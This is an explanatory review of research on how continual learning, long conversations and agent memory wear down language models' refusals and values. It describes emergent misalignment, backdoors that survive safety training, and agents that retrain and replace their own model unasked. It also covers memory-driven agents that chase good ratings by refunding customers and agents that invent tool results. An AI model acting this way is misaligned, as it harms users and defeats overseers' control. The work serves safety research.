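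An agent that gets better at using a computer will complete more unsafe tasks even if it is no more willing to attempt them, so the completion rate alone can't show whether its willingness changed. GPT-4o's ratings and the recorded runs help separate the two effects. The ratings show that unsafe intentions also rose in most categories. In the recorded runs, the original agent refused a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, while the trained agent opened an image editor and started work.

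Refusals can also decline while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to optimise the workflow around a Qwen2.5 model for success at coding. The winning workflow looks harmless: it generated three answers and picked the best. But refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation. Shao and colleagues also found that accumulated memories reduced refusals.

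### Emergent misalignment

These losses mostly affect the kinds of request that the training data made the model more likely to fulfil. Some training has a much broader effect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. The broad change must therefore have come from what the examples implied about the code writer's intentions.

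The leading explanation is that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. If the fine-tuning examples look like they were written by someone who deceives users, training can fit them by strengthening a deceitful character the model already knows how to imitate, and the model then also answers questions about medicine or politics as that character.

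In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. Features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters grew stronger, while those related to safety and to being an assistant grew weaker. When they amplified single features in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting single features in a misaligned model brought it back almost to normal.

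They then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and responses with the same content did. This is a concern for learning after release because a deployed assistant's experience consists largely of instructions and responses.

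*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that bad data from four unrelated domains acts through the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and that these directions exist before fine-tuning. Adding them to the internal activity of a model that had never been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more domains made the broad misalignment worse. An agent that learns a few bad lessons in each of many fields could therefore be at more risk than one that learns the same number in a single field.

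None of this fully explains what happened to the Absolute-Zero models, whose training data implied no bad intentions. Shao and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, which is that safety training comes late and may change a model only superficially, so almost any further training can erode it. Both mechanisms may well operate together, but a defence against one might not work against the other. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which models that learned to cheat for rewards went on to misbehave more broadly. This finding has some practical relevance to loops like Composer's, which taught the model to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands.

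### Protecting refusals during training

Gong and colleagues list several methods meant to preserve refusals, including Safe LoRA, SafeGrad and SafeMERGE. Safe LoRA constrains the update by adjusting the change in the weights to fit the directions that separate a safety-trained model from the same model without safety training. SafeGrad constrains the update at each training step.

To see how, let *g* be the gradient of the new task's error, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest. Let *s* be the same for a safety loss, which rises as the model refuses less. A training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, and so changes the safety loss by about −η(g·s). If g·s is negative, the step weakens refusals. The remedy is to subtract the conflicting part:

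g′ = g − ((g·s)/(s·s))s

The corrected gradient g′ now satisfies g′·s = 0, but this keeps the safety loss only approximately constant. Suppose a model has two weights, which start at (1, 0), and the safety loss is half their squared distance from (0, 0). The gradient *s* points directly away from (0, 0), so every corrected step is at right angles to that direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of length 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the squared distance. After 10,000 such steps, the squared distance has grown from 1 to 2 and the safety loss has doubled, even though g′·s was zero at every step.

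A small pull back towards refusing would stop this. Developers can provide it by mixing examples of refusals into the training data. Like replay, this makes a loss of refusals less likely but doesn't limit its size. Shao and colleagues add that developers have little control over the data when an agent generates its own. This objection is weaker for a company that runs the training loop itself, because it can add any examples it wants.

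Merging does give a limit. After each update, the developer averages the new weights with those of the original model and keeps only a share *t* of the change. If no update moves a weight by more than *U*, then after any number of merges the weight is within tU/(1 − t) of its original value. The proof is by induction. The distance starts at zero, and if it is within the limit before an update, then after the update and the merge it is at most

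t(tU/(1 − t) + U) = tU/(1 − t)

For t = 0.5 the limit is *U*, and for t = 0.9 it is 9*U*. As with leakage in flight controllers, the drawback is that the model gradually forgets whatever it is no longer trained on. SafeMERGE reduces this forgetting by merging only the layers that have moved away from safe behaviour, though the limit then covers only those layers. In either case, the invariant limits the distance between weights but does not determine how many refusals a model can lose within that distance.

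In the strongest recent result, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing harmful directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning resulted in a misaligned-answer rate of 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the same directions from the gradient left the rate at 26.6%. A likely reason is that strengthening a character can't reduce the training loss when that character is absent from the activity, whereas a constraint on the gradient still lets the weights change in other ways that bring the character out. If so, methods that constrain only the weights may miss this kind of failure.

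A rate of zero is impressive, but the same paper notes that reported rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on the questions asked. A defence that survives one fine-tuning run may also fail after a hundred. Gong and colleagues consider it an open question whether protections established for one version of a model last through a long series of varied updates, as an invariant must.

### Restoring refusals after each update

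A developer can instead let training weaken refusals and then repair them. Shao and colleagues gave the 7B Base model a short round of safety training after its self-training. The model's safe rate on HarmBench, which had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, rose to 62.75%. This recovered 13 of the 18 lost safe responses, but took extra computing time.

Whether such repairs are good enough over many cycles depends on whether each one closes a fixed share of the gap to the original or recovers a fixed number of points, which a single repair can't show. Suppose every cycle of learning removes 4.5 points. If each repair closes 72% of the gap, as this one did, the gap left after each repair levels off at about 1.7 points. If each repair instead recovers 3.25 points, the gap grows by 1.25 points per cycle, and almost none of the original 64% remains after 51 cycles.

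*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post, describes a hypothetical routine of this kind. Each day, a deployed model would learn from its work and undergo a small amount of character training, which instils the traits its developer wants, before being redeployed. The post bases this routine on the frequent retraining of Cursor's Composer. But Jackson and colleagues describe no character training in that loop, only evaluations before each release, so nobody has yet tested the daily routine there.

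Preservation aims to keep the property true after every training step, while restoration makes it true only at release. This difference needn't matter to users if no unrepaired version reaches them. Developers can treat the learning and the repair as a single update, followed by a gate that compares the refusal rate with the reference version's. The gate can then guarantee the invariant "Every released version refuses at least 98.5% of these requests", even if the versions in between refuse far less. The repair only makes a candidate more likely to pass the gate.

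Passing the test doesn't prove that the repair undid the underlying change. Where weight edits made after fine-tuning failed to remove emergent misalignment, other questions could still bring it out. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which hidden behaviours, planted to appear only in response to a certain trigger, survived later safety training. The dispositions best known for surviving further training are ones that developers wanted to remove. Screening the training data may not help either, since one model can pass a trait to another through generated data that never mentions the trait.

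These routines also assume that somebody decides when training happens. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports that coding agents with access to training tools sometimes retrained and replaced the model they ran on without being told to.

### What the job rewards

The post about daily character training is one of six in the sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. One of the post's main arguments is that learning on the job is a new phase of training with a different objective, which is to do the agent's job well. Today safety training comes near the end, so little later training can weaken it. Developers can also inspect the training tasks beforehand and remove those that would teach bad habits. If an agent does most of its learning on the job, the last tasks it learns from are ones that nobody chose with safety in mind.

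The post gives examples from human work, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time and people who sell for a living often get better at manipulation. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Jobs that last for weeks might add to the pressure by rewarding an agent for pursuing distant results with whatever means work.

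Composer shows what such a reward might look like. Jackson and colleagues judged one improved version partly by how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message, which fell by 3.13%. Users are quite likely to send such a message when the model declines their request. If the reward counts these messages, it will slightly favour compliance every time. The effect could be tiny because most coding requests are harmless. Jackson and colleagues report no measurements of refusals.

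The sequence doesn't present this drift as inevitable. Many jobs give an agent no reason to behave badly, and the possible damage depends on whether people can read the updates and how far the updates can move the agent from the version its developer tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that better character training will withstand even heavy fine-tuning, and describes it as somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public. Continual learning could even help, because a developer who sees an agent misbehave in a new situation could correct it quickly. It is unclear, though, whether a method that teaches skills efficiently would teach good conduct equally well.

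### Whether reflection changes goals

An agent's goals might also change because it thinks about them. The sequence borrows the idea of value systematization from AI researcher Richard Ngo. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. For example, someone who starts from common-sense morality may become a utilitarian who cares mainly about total welfare. Similarly, a model might start with a list of things it refuses to do, conclude that these refusals all serve to prevent harm, and then meet a case in which refusing seems to cause more harm than helping. If it follows the principle and helps, it has lost a refusal without any training on harmful data.

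*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that even an agent built only to be good at reaching goals will be able to question them, because planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. The agent may question its deeper goals when two of them conflict, when it faces a situation for which people have no clear preferences, or when its picture of the world changes. For example, an agent that values conscious welfare might become convinced that consciousness doesn't exist. Some developers encourage such reflection. Anthropic writes in its constitution for its Claude models that it hopes Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them.

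An agent that learns continually can store the conclusions it reaches in this way, and copies that share its memory can adopt them too.

This argument has much less evidence behind it than the one about rewards. It relies mainly on analogies with human philosophers, and one experiment the sequence suggests for others is training models with conflicting goals to see how those goals shift. *Perspectives on continual learning*, the sequence's survey of AI safety researchers, found that eight out of nine expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals. Only three out of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents able to do most of the world's paid work. One respondent thought conflicts between goals could well prompt reflection, but saw less reason for an agent with a single unified goal to replace it. The survey was small and informal, and the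 respondents had read an earlier draft, so the numbers mainly show that informed people disagree.

It is also unclear whether a developer should want an agent's values to be invariant. The sequence regards some revision as desirable and even necessary, because the kind of reasoning that could lead an agent to endorse mass killing to end suffering has also led people to care about animals. The survey post reports a suggestion from Steven Byrnes's work on AI modelled on the brain, which is to start fresh copies of the original model and have them monitor the one that has been learning, though Byrnes considers this far from a guarantee. A monitor with the original values would also tend to object to any change in them, including an improvement, so a person would still have to decide which changes to allow.

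## How long conversations change a model with fixed weights

A model can behave differently at the end of a long conversation than at the start, even if nobody retrains it. A language model writes one token at a time, and it calculates the probabilities for each token from all the text in its context window, including the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any documents it has read. The same weights can therefore produce different probabilities as the conversation adds text.

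Here the state *z* in p(· | z, x) is the conversation so far. A typical refusal test sends each request in a new session, so it measures the model only where *z* is nearly empty. By turn 200, *z* may hold a hundred thousand tokens in a combination no tester has tried. Every message is a permitted update, and nobody has proved that an arbitrary message leaves a model's refusals intact, so the second condition of the induction has not been established. People can deliberately use long contexts to weaken refusals, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that ordinary use can lead to the same failures.

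### Evidence that adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe learning from context as Bayesian updating. Suppose a model could follow its usual pattern of behaviour or some unusual one, and let *o* be the odds in favour of the unusual one. By Bayes' rule, each item in the context multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much better the item fits the unusual pattern. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

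log o = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here *b* is the log of the odds before any evidence, *N* is the number of items and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, lets later items count less than earlier ones. The last term describes activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's internal activity. The steering has strength *m*, and *a* measures its effect. The probability of the unusual behaviour is o/(1 + o).

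Take a model with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, no steering, and evidence that doubles the odds each time (α = 0):

| Items in context | Odds | Probability of unusual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8 to 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 512 to 1,000 | 33.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97.0% |

The property "the model will probably behave as usual" holds through the ninth item and fails from the tenth, so it has a horizon and is not an invariant. A stricter property, that the probability of unusual behavior stays below 1%, fails at the fourth item. Early tests give little warning of the failure at the tenth item. A developer who measured this probability after zero and three items and extrapolated linearly would expect it to be about 2.4% at the tenth.

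Short tests mostly measure *b*, and improving *b* alone has a limited effect on the horizon. If safety training made the unusual behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start, the odds would become even after 20 items instead of ten. Steering away from the behaviour has a similar limit, because it subtracts a constant from a sum that keeps growing. Discounting helps more. With α = 0.5, four items double the odds twice and a hundred double them ten times, so the horizon moves from the tenth item to the hundredth.

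To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each about a trait such as narcissism or a belief such as that life has no meaning. They put up to 128 questions in the context, all answered in line with the trait or belief, and measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to answer a new question the same way. The probability rose along the S-shaped curve that the formula predicts. The formula's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98 for held-out data and at 0.97 for the point where the odds become even. Results were similar for two other small models and for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the traits after only a few examples.

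The fit is impressive, but the held-out data differed from the rest in steering strength, not context length, so it doesn't show that a formula fitted to short contexts would predict behaviour in much longer ones. All the evidence also pointed the same way, whereas in an ordinary conversation some items will favour the unusual behaviour and others the usual one, and the odds may never become even.

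### Drift in ordinary conversations

Some of the change comes from the debates and texts in a model's context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated positions before and after debating or reading. GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's answers on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read long texts on political topics. The paper also tested the models' actions, using tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, their stated positions moved in the first few rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A monitor that checked only stated positions might therefore conclude too early that a model had stopped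 changing.

Losing track of an instruction is a fault in itself, unlike changing position after a good argument. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving 11 models a standing instruction, such as to make every reply snarky, and then asking 50 everyday questions in a row. Accuracy on a single instruction fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, and by 38% when there were three instructions from the start. When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, so the models could still follow instructions. Accuracy then tended to fall faster than before.

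*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces a common explanation, attention decay, to work from 2024. As the conversation grows, the opening instruction makes up a smaller part of what the model attends to, and newer text outweighs it.

Voice assistants show a similar decline. In *IHBench* (2026), which tests how they recover from interruptions, success became less likely with each turn in 24 of 26 model configurations. At the average rate of decline, the odds of success halve about every 23 turns. Two of OpenAI's GPT Realtime models showed no decline, so the effect isn't inevitable.

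Splitting a task over several turns can also make a model perform worse, even in a short conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance fell by an average of 39% when users revealed their requirements gradually instead of all at once, mainly because results became less reliable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to models misreading what users want, not to a loss of ability, though the distinction may matter little for safety. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions and found that presenting the possible answers one after another made the models less accurate and less likely to abstain when a suggestion was wrong.

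The longest conversations in these studies come from *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, of up to 2,484 user turns. At various points the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the test could not affect the session. They compared each answer with one given after meaningless filler text of the same length. After real coding work, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite language.

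This drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Its size is uncertain, because the average was positive for some of the five AI judges that scored the answers and negative for others. Models also differed widely. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, Claude Fable 5.1 drifted less, and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all. The measure covers manner and stated preferences, so it is weak evidence of whether a model would still refuse a dangerous request.

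One short reminder largely restored the model's original manner. This is not surprising, because the reminder included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and some of the test questions were about preferences. Ding and colleagues regard the reminder as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift.

### Does drift level off?

A decline over 50 turns could continue or stop. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at an equilibrium. They measured the divergence D between a model's output probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation, and modelled how it changes from one turn to the next. In simplified form,

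D_{t+1} − D* = λ(D_t − D*) + noise

where D* is the equilibrium and λ is the share of a deviation that survives to the next turn. If λ lies between 0 and 1 and the noise never exceeds ε, then a deviation of at most ε/(1 − λ) stays within that limit forever. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 2, for example, the limit is 4, and a deviation of 4 becomes at most 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. This is a true invariant, with the same proof as the limit on merged weights. If real conversations obeyed it, a developer could say something definite about turn 200.

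The experiments don't establish that a restoring force limits divergence. In one, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made conflicting requests, such as to add a personal anecdote. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline for about ten turns. Divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, however, the fitted λ was about −0.05, so almost nothing carried over between turns. Unrelated random readings around a fixed average would give nearly the same result without a restoring force.

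The fit for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of the original rules also contradicts the theory, because its λ of about −1.4 implies swings that grow with every turn. The reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in the customer simulations, but in the rewriting task they slightly raised Llama 70B's estimated equilibrium. The reference is GPT-4.1 rather than the model's own tested behaviour, so if both models drifted in the same direction, the distance between them would not show it.

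The studies that found steady decline are therefore better evidence about instructions over dozens of turns, though a slow approach to an equilibrium would also look like steady decline at first. Work on assigned characters suggests where such an equilibrium might lie. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play characters such as a vampire for over 100 rounds. The characters faded, and the models became more like the same models with no assigned character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports the same over 100 turns, with sarcastic models becoming milder and cold ones warmer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) finds that when models talk to each other, each tends towards its own characteristic end state.

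A return to default behaviour can improve safety. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing characters were at first more likely than usual to comply with unsafe requests, but refused more of them as the conversation went on. In the interview-style conversations, they also refused harmless requests more often. These conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

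The findings are consistent with each other if what a model learns in training tends to last through a conversation and what it takes from the context tends to fade. In that case, a firm that tells its purchasing agent at the start of a session to ask before spending over 500 euros should expect the agent to follow that instruction less reliably as the session goes on. A refusal learned in training may last longer, but that depends on the model staying near its default, and some conversations move it away.

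### A floor under one internal activation

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this movement inside the network. They had three open-weight models answer questions as themselves and as 275 characters, and recorded the activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Subtracting the average activation for the characters from the average for the default assistant gives a direction *v*, the assistant axis. The component of an activation *h* along this direction, written ⟨h, v⟩, indicates how close the model is to its default character.

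In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, as the user became more delusional, Qwen 3 32B told them they were "touching the edges of something real". The latest user message predicted a model's position well but hardly predicted the change from its previous reply. This suggests that the subject at turn 200 may matter more than the number of turns before it, although earlier turns influence what the user says next.

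To keep models near their default, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping. It replaces *h* with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest permitted component and *v* has length 1. Suppose τ is 5. If the component is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the component to exactly 5. The rest of the activation stays the same. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

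"The component is at least τ in every capped layer" is then an invariant of the running model. The software enforces it again at each token, as projection does for weights, so it holds at turn 200 whatever the user has written. The cap adds whatever is needed to bring the component up to τ, whereas Bigelow and colleagues' steering always adds the same amount, which enough evidence can overcome.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful question with an assigned character. It caused no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat too favorable. None of the tests covered fiction, where a writer may want the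 model to move away from its usual voice.

The 60% figure comes from short prompts. The evidence for long conversations is a handful of case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the cap on. In one conversation, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and in another it suggested contact with other people instead of offering to be the user's only companion.

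### What the floor does not cover

The invariant concerns a number inside the network, and the model can still behave harmfully while it holds. Without capping, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of the test prompts, so a 60% reduction still leaves harmful answers to at least a quarter of the prompts, all with the component above the floor. One direction can't separate good characters from bad ones. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. Together, all the directions they found for differences between characters account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

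The threshold may also be wrong for a particular conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. With an English threshold, the cap would alter normal replies in a language where they lie below it, and a model could drift a long way before the cap had any effect in a language where they lie far above it. Drift in coding sessions may need a different remedy, since Ding and colleagues could not restore the original manner by steering along the one axis they tried.

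Lu and colleagues studied non-frontier models that did not use extended reasoning, and an AI played the user in most of their conversations. They also expect that some of the assistant's character is not represented as a linear direction. A developer who retrains the model would have to check the axis and the threshold again, because both come from the old weights.

A cruder safeguard is to reset the state by ending the session. A developer who stops every conversation after 50 turns has to test behaviour only up to turn 50, and software outside the model can enforce the limit. Ding and colleagues examined 169 points at which coding agents had summarised the conversation to save space and found almost no average change in drift, so summarising is no substitute for a reset. However, a full reset removes earlier context from the same task, which helped the models fill in their tool calls correctly.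 It also fails to clear the state if the agent has saved memories that it will read in the next session.

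## How stored memories change an agent's safety

Like a long conversation, stored memories change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights, but their effect continues after the session ends. A memory can also affect users and tasks unrelated to the session that produced it.

### From a note to an instruction

Most memory systems follow the same basic steps. During or after a task, a language model records what seems worth keeping. It occasionally condenses several entries into one, such as a summary or a general strategy. When a new task arrives, the software searches for the entries that look most relevant and adds them to the context window with the user's request. The model may then treat them as facts, examples or instructions.

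Chen and colleagues sort these steps into seven operations: adding, abstracting, activating, modifying, forgetting, propagating and migrating. Propagating means copying an entry to another agent or context. Migrating means converting it into a form with different capabilities, as when an agent turns a note into a skill it can execute.

These operations can make a true and harmless entry unsafe without any tampering, because they can change how long it lasts, where it applies and what it can be used to decide. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, three notes record that a user prefers short answers in a particular project. A summary that mentions the project keeps the preference limited to it. If the summary leaves the project out, the preference applies to everything the user asks, perhaps including a medical question where a short answer would omit a warning. If the summary also leaves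 out that this was a preference, the agent may treat it as a rule in a later session.

Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store an entry from permission to let it influence an action. For example, the purchasing agent may store the supplier's remark that its orders need no approval, but the remark should not authorise a payment.

### Refusals after learning on software tasks

Shao and colleagues tested whether honest, useful memories could weaken refusals. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts (unrelated to the computer-use agent SEAgent). The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds. This learning raised its success rate on 50 such tasks from 46% to 60%.

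They then gave the model the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen. In the first test, the prompt only told it to be a helpful coding assistant. In the second, the prompt also contained the strategies and memories from the software tasks. The model refused 159 requests (99.4%) in the first test and 87 (54.4%) in the second. Successful attacks rose from one (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). In the other 40 cases in the second test, the model neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a successful attack.

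The weights were the same in both tests, so the added text must have caused the drop. But that text was longer than the short prompt, was about coding, and included an invitation to learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks". Comparing it with an almost empty prompt can't show which of these differences mattered, and a longer context might lower refusals whatever it contains. A control with filler text of the same length, which Ding and colleagues used, would separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of length.

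In one mitigation, Shao and colleagues told the model to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. Refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, while the success rate on software tasks stayed at 60%. These changes occurred even though the mitigation made the context slightly longer, so length is probably not the whole explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because the mitigation also included warnings suited to the task, such as a reminder about safety when writing code, and these might raise refusals in any long context.

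A second experiment used a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, and a different memory system, AgentNet's, which saves past attempts and retrieves the relevant ones. After the model gathered experience on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and attack success rose from 53.1% to 75.0%. Fixing bugs and solving exercises are harmless, so safety declined in both experiments without an attacker or bad data. Chen and colleagues cite a further study in which experience from harmless tasks also made agents that browse the web or act in physical settings more likely to act and less likely to refuse.

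A likely reason is that these memories mostly record successes, with many examples of an assistant doing what somebody asked and few or none of it declining. In Bigelow and colleagues' terms, each memory adds a little evidence for the pattern "this assistant completes coding tasks". If this is right, keeping some correct refusals in memory should help. Chen and colleagues propose that future tests measure the share of refusals, safe aborts, failures and corrections that an agent retains or consults when it chooses what to learn.

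### Copying what earned good ratings

An agent can also learn from its memories to put good ratings ahead of the interests of the people it serves. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model saw six past interactions, three successful and three not, and then a new request. In one, the records showed that giving refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy only 2%. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, the agent refunded the customer's latest order and did not answer the question.

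In one of three runs, the models gave these numbers of unsafe responses, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
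| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Human and Gemini judgments differed on at most two cases per model. No model gave an unsafe response without memories, so the memories caused the unsafe responses.

Shao and colleagues suggest that models resist a misleading record when the stakes are high. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Claude 4 Sonnet advised going to an emergency room at once, even though that advice had a low satisfaction rate in the records. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead reassured the user and suggested deep breathing. Stakes can't be the full explanation, because Claude responded unsafely in six of the ten medical cases and in none of the financial ones. At least one financial case involved an obvious crime, stealing from a grandmother's retirement account, which may be easier to recognise than bad medical advice.

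The cases are also extreme. In the service cases, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and the records made the wrong action look almost certain to reach that score. The cases show how models act on a badly skewed record, but not how often such records arise.

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B as both the customer and the agent. The agent's memory started empty and filled with its own interactions and their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

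One simulated history can't show how common such collapses are. The paper also leaves unclear what earned a high rating, because the rating instructions it prints come from a sales test in which only lying about a drone scores well. Still, the simulation shows that a single memory can break a property that held for 50 rounds. A gate that tested the agent at round 50 would have approved it. Self-training, by contrast, reduced refusals gradually.

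Telling the models to treat memories as references lowered the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Shao and colleagues conclude that such prompts do not address the cause, since removing the memories eliminates the problem while prompting only reduces it.

Another experiment tested whether memory makes agents more likely to invent results when a tool is broken. With about 1,300 stored plans from research tasks, Qwen3-Coder invented results in 22 of 30 cases, compared with 19 without them. GPT-4.1 did so in 21 cases with the plans and 18 without. Differences of three cases could easily be due to chance.

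### Misleading memories over several rounds

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's memory already contains misleading entries. It has 108 question cases on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 workflow cases in which the agent uses tools such as e-mail. Each case mixes correct and misleading memories. The misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out something important. For example, a memory might record that a medicine relieves headaches but not who should avoid it.

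Each case runs for three rounds of related requests. After each round, the software adds the model's response to its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers. Averaged over nine models, the rates of unsafe responses were:

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
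| Workflows, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

On the workflow cases, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe responses rose from round to round because the later requests were harder, and the misleading memories hardly mattered. The rates were 78.3%, 83.1% and 89.2% without memory, and 77.1%, 86.9% and 89.2% with it. The other model tested this way showed much the same pattern.

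On the questions, memory raised the average unsafe rate in the first round from 40.1% to 78.8% for the three models that Xie and colleagues also tested without it. A fair way to measure the effect of feedback is to compare unsafe rates with and without it in the same round. By round three, feedback had added 10.3 percentage points on the questions and 5.8 on the workflows.

Xie and colleagues also gave the models a tool for correcting misleading entries before responding. On the questions, this cut the average unsafe rate in round one to 38.3%, compared with 55.5% for a written safety instruction. Some of the gain may have come from web search, which the models received with the tool. On the workflows, where they had no search, the tool lowered the rate in round three only from 84.3% to 75.7%. Most models also got worse at recognising misleading entries in later rounds. The tool depends on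 the model's judgement, so a model that accepts a false memory as true can use it to change a correct memory into a false one.

### Properties a memory store could preserve

An invariant must be a property that software can check or enforce whenever the memory changes. Chen and colleagues use "invariant preservation" to mean that the conditions that made an entry safe still hold after each operation on it. Their survey suggests three properties that could serve as invariants: every entry has a recorded origin, storing an entry never increases its authority, and deleting an entry also removes everything derived from it.

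A memory system can guarantee that every entry has a complete record of its origin if its software, not the model, writes that record. Whenever the model writes a summary, the software lists everything in the model's context as a possible source. The list will often include sources that the summary didn't use, but it will not omit any that came through the context. If every existing entry has a complete list and every new entry inherits the lists of its sources, every entry will still have a complete list after any number of summaries.

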